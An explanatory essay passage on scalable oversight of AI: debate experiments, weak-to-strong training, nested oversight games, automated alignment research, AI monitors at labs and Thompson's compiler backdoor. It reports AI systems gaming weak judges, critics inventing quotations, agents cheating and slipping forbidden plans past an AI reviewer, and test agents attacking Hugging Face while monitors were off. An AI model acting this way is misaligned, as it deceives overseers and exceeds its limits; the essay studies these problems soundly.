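In Carro's study, people improved to 58% accuracy after a debate, while those who talked to a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. But the groups started at different levels, and with about 100 people in each condition, chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between their final scores. An accuracy of 58% is also not much better than tossing a coin. When groups of judges voted after reading the debate, giving more weight to confident members, they were right 65% of the time.

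The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 might be due to chance, but a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, had a statistically significant fall from 72% to 48%. Of the five larger models that judged without added instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly.

Nobody hid a text from the people in this study, but the debaters still knew facts that those people didn't. Someone who has never heard of supersonic airliners, for example, needs information more than help with reasoning. The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that debate can give people information they lack. There is weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who has the information but can't reason as well as the debaters. That evidence comes mainly from AI judges and varies with the models used.

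Very weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did 2.8% to 3.7% worse. These results come from one pair of advisers. Cooperation also removes some of the protection that debate is meant to provide, because two advisers who share a mistake have no reason to look for it.

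### Winning by rhetoric

A judge may also favour the better speaker over the one with the better case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates between AI systems about who committed the crime in a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had the same evidence. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include logical fallacies, jargon, extra length, or an early claim meant to stick in the judge's mind.

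These changes moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to show that any one of the four tricks worked by itself. The researchers kept only rewritten speeches that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so tricks chosen without this filter might work less well. But a system that trains on thousands of verdicts could learn what moves its judges most.

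### Training with a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether this happens. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it only on the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in this training, so they could see when the model started to persuade the judge without solving the problems. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system learns to earn a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

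Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add comments to its solutions that imitated the judge, and more than halfway through training it was doing this almost every time. When the researchers trained the same model to act as a critic too, accuracy peaked slightly higher and did not collapse:

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
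|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

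But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words, which also stops it from explaining a subtle error properly. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the other side had misread the question. Letting the other side reply helped the judge, although both sides then resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit current AI judges unless developers restrict them. They also report that a similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026 improved accuracy, but its critic misled the judge with false objections.

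Developers can also train a strong system to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when the larger model played a helpful role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. They repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier learned to catch the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds.

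As training went on, people with little time to check the solutions became better at judging the helpful ones. These people had not taken part in the training, so what made a solution clear to a small model also seems to have made it clearer to people. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but its solutions became harder to follow. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training that can make good arguments clearer can make bad ones more convincing. The researchers also needed problems with known answers to train the verifier, and they would not have known answers for a new theory of ageing.

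## Who checks the checkers when AI systems oversee other AI systems?

In the debate experiments, AI models often served as judges and critics, so anyone who relies on their verdicts needs a reason to trust them too. AI companies now face this problem daily. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Staff can't read everything these agents do, so other AI systems check most of it and staff look at a small part. Outsiders see some of what the staff know.

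A citizen who wants to know whether a new model is safe is therefore at the end of a long trust chain:

| Who relies | On whom | What they can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | The model doing the work | Its actions, code and written reasoning | That the written reasoning matches what drives the model |
| Laboratory staff | The AI reviewer | The cases it sends them, and its record on cases with known answers | That the other cases were harmless |
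| Outside auditors | The staff | The records and systems the company opens to them | That nothing important lies elsewhere |
| Legislators | The auditors | Who did the audit and what they concluded | That the auditors knew what to look for |
| The public | Legislators, auditors and the press | Whether any harm has become visible | Nearly everything else |

As with a message that passes through several people, errors build up along this chain unless some links catch earlier mistakes.

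### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI asked whether a strong model can learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of human supervisors and a larger one in place of a future system that outstrips them. They trained the small model on right answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained the larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on right answers, to see how well it could do, and calculated

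share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and a larger student model scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the teacher's labels. With the teacher's labels, the student has closed half the gap between 60% and 90%. Burns and his co-authors typically got about this result on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4. The share rose to nearly 80% when they also encouraged the student to be confident in its predictions. The student closed much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies train chatbots.

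A student can outdo its teacher because it already knows much from its earlier training, so the labels only have to bring out the right abilities. The student may not pick up the teacher's mistakes if they are scattered, because they fit no simple rule. But a teacher that marks every long proof as wrong will teach the student to reject long proofs. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that the student is limited mainly by the quality of the weak teacher and by what the training rewards, and that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's errors.

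Burns and colleagues pointed out that their test may have been too easy. GPT-4 had been trained on a lot of human writing, so human-level answers were probably not hard to draw out of it. Future models will also be good at predicting people, and may imitate human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The researchers also needed the right answers to calculate how much of the gap they had recovered. A company could train a model in the same way on questions nobody can answer, but it wouldn't know how well the training had worked.

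### Checking in stages

Perhaps the gap at each step could be smaller if people checked a slightly stronger model, which checked a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this *nested scalable oversight* and estimate how often it would succeed. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to see through or stop a "Houdini". They gave each model a chess-style Elo rating in each role and compared these ratings with its general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

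They then estimated the chance of success when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
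| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

Debate seems to do best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

The calculation multiplies the chances of success at each stage, because a single failure ruins the whole plan. To see when extra stages help, suppose the final system is rated 800 points above the first Guard. Checking and deceiving could be equally hard for players of equal ability, or checking could be easier by as much as 400 points.

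| Stages | Success if checking and deceiving are equally hard | Success if checking is easier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

With two stages, each Guard faces a Houdini 400 points above it. If checking gives each Guard a 400-point advantage, the two are evenly matched, and the Guards have a one in four chance of winning both games. Adding stages makes each game easier for the Guard but creates another chance to fail. If checking gives no advantage, a single stage is best, but it is still very unlikely to succeed.

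These figures are not forecasts, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and were only playing assigned roles, and the games are simple. Engels and colleagues also warn that real stages may depend on one another. Each model that passes goes on to check its successor, so a fault that one Guard misses could become part of the next Guard. But even the best figure in the example would be a very poor safety record. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, want the chance of reactor core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

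### Buying research one cannot judge

AI companies also hope that AI systems will do much of the *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) argued that people who couldn't do a piece of work themselves usually can't hire someone else to do it successfully either. He gave the example of his uncle in the septic business, who hired a developer to make a simple app to track customers and got a mess.

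Readers objected that people routinely buy things they couldn't make. Tim Cook couldn't have designed an iPhone by himself. Wentworth replied that such purchases mostly work when the buyer could have done each part, or when the product is standard enough for other experts to notice bad work. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of what should help. Another reader said that nobody needs to write code to see that an app is slow. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle would have needed to know some programming to pick a competent developer.

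A commenter called DirectedEvolution gave a better reply: buyers don't need expertise when the outcome of the whole project is easy to check. President Kennedy, for example, could have offered a large reward to whoever landed astronauts on the moon, because anyone could tell whether they had done it. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody in his time had a standard method for testing one. DirectedEvolution largely agreed that alignment research as a whole is more like the vaccine, but thought that parts of it could already be tested.

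Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose parts of that kind. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small models, including flattery, deception and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and comparing scores. Each score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, or standard tests. With two benchmarks, a method that went 64% of the way to a perfect score on one and 1% on the other would get only 8%, so agents couldn't do well by improving on a single test. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark secret from them.

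The leading methods improved results on the secret benchmark for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which human researchers had offered ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

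This is good evidence that people can delegate alignment research when they have a good test for it. It doesn't refute Wentworth, because the people who built and selected the tests had already supplied much of the expertise he thinks a buyer needs. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

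The agents' main checker was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8. It approved the code for each method before the agents could run it, and afterwards it read suspicious records to check whether an agent had cheated. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same work hoping for a luckier score, and a few had tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since a copy of the same model might miss the same things.

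### The same model without a test

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running this model the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rated the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work.

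A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Still, two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI system had written the work they were marking and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. A reviewing program that was given only the finished paper never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. It flagged many of the faults that the human authors later found, but listed them among lots of minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A more lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

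The strict reviewer's rejections don't show that it could recognise bad research. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it would have accepted a good one. If a reviewer rejects everything, its rejections are no evidence that a paper is bad (their likelihood ratio is 1).

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of AI-written papers, based on an AI reviewer's scores. Papers by Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 5.45, compared with 5.34 for human papers that a leading conference had rejected and 5.59 for those it had accepted. The averages for accepted and rejected papers differ by only 0.25 points, while the scores of Claude Code's papers had a standard deviation of 0.7. If the human papers' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, an accepted paper is only about 1.3 times as likely as a rejected one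 to score above the midpoint between the two averages.

That may be partly the conference's fault. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. In Kirgis and colleagues' own study, the original authors were slower and more expensive reviewers, but they had spent months on the same question and could say exactly where the argument failed.

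### Mistakes that survive review

Wentworth's buyer may not hear about problems even from an honest researcher. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that delegated research could produce a convincing but false case that a new system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Training on people's approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them.

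Individual findings can be correct and still mislead someone who combines them badly. Suppose a safe model always passes ten safety tests, while an unsafe one normally passes each test half the time. But there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case an unsafe model passes every one. A safe model is then only about 10 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass all ten. An unsafe model passes any single test 55% of the time, so someone who treated the tests as independent would calculate a ratio of 1/0.55¹⁰, or about 400.

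In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a company could release a dangerous system before that happens. Their argument is about future systems, and they don't estimate how likely such a release is. Chen and colleagues' results don't contradict the argument, because they deliberately chose faults they could measure.

### A model that rates its own share of the work

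In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no human involved. At level 4 Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5.

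IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic rated the automation of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and other work records and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude then studied how people and AI systems did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated that work was.

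If Claude tends to overrate its own contributions, the separate copy doing the rating probably will too. The ratings could also be too low, for example if the records omit routine work that AI did. A constant bias in the rater is unlikely to explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, but the 26% itself is less certain than it looks. People could check the figure by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic says other laboratories could reproduce the index with outside validation (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

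Asking staff how much AI helps them might not be more accurate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on such a survey. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

### What reaches a person

Anthropic says an AI monitor checks every action its agents propose before they carry it out. In August this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reads records of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. Mint reports that around 50 of these go to a person.

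So people see about one flagged record in 2,000, and AI systems choose which one. This is a sensible use of their time if the ranking is good, but they can learn little from the top 50 cases about what the ranking misses. Staff could find out more by also reading a random sample. If 1% of the other flagged records contained something serious, a person who read 300 of them at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that did. Finding much rarer problems would take far larger samples, and the reader would still have to recognise them.

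In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. When it ran them afterwards, they readily flagged the activity. OpenAI also says its staff had seen warning signs since late May but treated them as ordinary security problems. The tests resumed on July 7th, four days before the attack began. Better AI reviewers wouldn't have helped much, because people decided where to run the monitors and what the warnings meant.

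Relying on AI may also make people worse at checking it. The doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres did worse without AI after they got used to working with it, though there may have been other causes. Nobody has shown that the same happens to people who review AI research, but such a decline would be easy to miss. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the 100 mistakes a system makes in a year, so 50 get through. Some years later she catches only 40%, but the system has improved and makes only 50 mistakes, so 30 get through. The results look better even though her skill has declined, and she would be less help if a new system made more mistakes.

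Programmers may be losing some of this practice already. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now slows the company's work, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. Claude also reviews every change, and Anthropic found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That is a useful gain, since the checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, but Claude's review would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

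One remedy is to plant known mistakes in the cases reviewers check and count how many they find, as some airports do with images of weapons in luggage scans. A company could also have staff review some cases before they see the AI system's opinion. This would take time, but it would keep them in practice and show whether their skill was declining.

### Outsiders in the laboratory

METR's review shows both the value and the limits of an outside check. The report it examined argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. After reviewing the original report, METR wrote an updated review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). But the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not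 the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

METR also investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published its findings in August. It looked at what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Nobody could have learned this from the damage alone. But METR had to infer the agents' aims partly from what they wrote, which may be incomplete, and the investigation came after the attack was over.

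Outside evaluators who work inside a company might notice a problem sooner. In September Anthropic repeated a plan to bring in people from several outside organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company would give them access to its systems, processes and data comparable to what its employees have. Their job would include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. For example, they could ask to see unmonitored tests, which a reviewer who receives a finished report might not know about.

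But an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has a reason not to offend the company. If the company also chooses its evaluators, it can pick lenient ones. Choosing evaluators at random, as Guerrero proposes for expert witnesses, would help if enough people are qualified to do the work.

Legislators can require checks instead of leaving them to a company's goodwill. Illinois has turned to an audit law and California to a registry of auditors. A legislator can vote for such measures without understanding how a model works, but somebody has to decide who is competent to audit one. The public can use a registry to see which auditors have been accepted, but, like the medical degrees that Goldman discussed, a place on it is only as reliable as the judgement of the people who grant it. An audit law is similarly weak if it doesn't specify what the auditors must be able to see.

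### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 why inspection can't remove the need to trust someone. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described a rigged version of a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it added a secret way in. Whenever it translated a clean copy of its own source code, it built the same tampering into the new compiler. A programmer could read all the source code for both programs and find nothing wrong, because the tampering existed only in the translated versions.

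Thompson really built this compiler, and some colleagues copied it. They never found the secret way in, but they noticed that the compiler grew every time it translated itself.

A trained AI model is like the translated program, because nobody can yet read its billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code. AI models also help make other models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 do part of the training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Using about 2,400 examples, Sonnet brought the model to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A person could read all 2,400 examples and still not know everything the model had learned from them.

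In 2009 David Wheeler described a defence against Thompson's trick. A programmer translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, and uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the final version exactly matches the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler does what its source code says. The second compiler can contain tricks of its own, as long as none of them affects how it translates this source code.

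A company could similarly ask a rival's model to check its own. But it would have no exact copy for comparison, and models from different companies share many mistakes. Even with Wheeler's method, someone still has to read the source code and judge whether it is safe. Thompson thought it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. For an AI model, these include the staff who chose its training data, tests and monitors. An outsider has better reason to trust them if someone else has seen their records and is free to contradict them.
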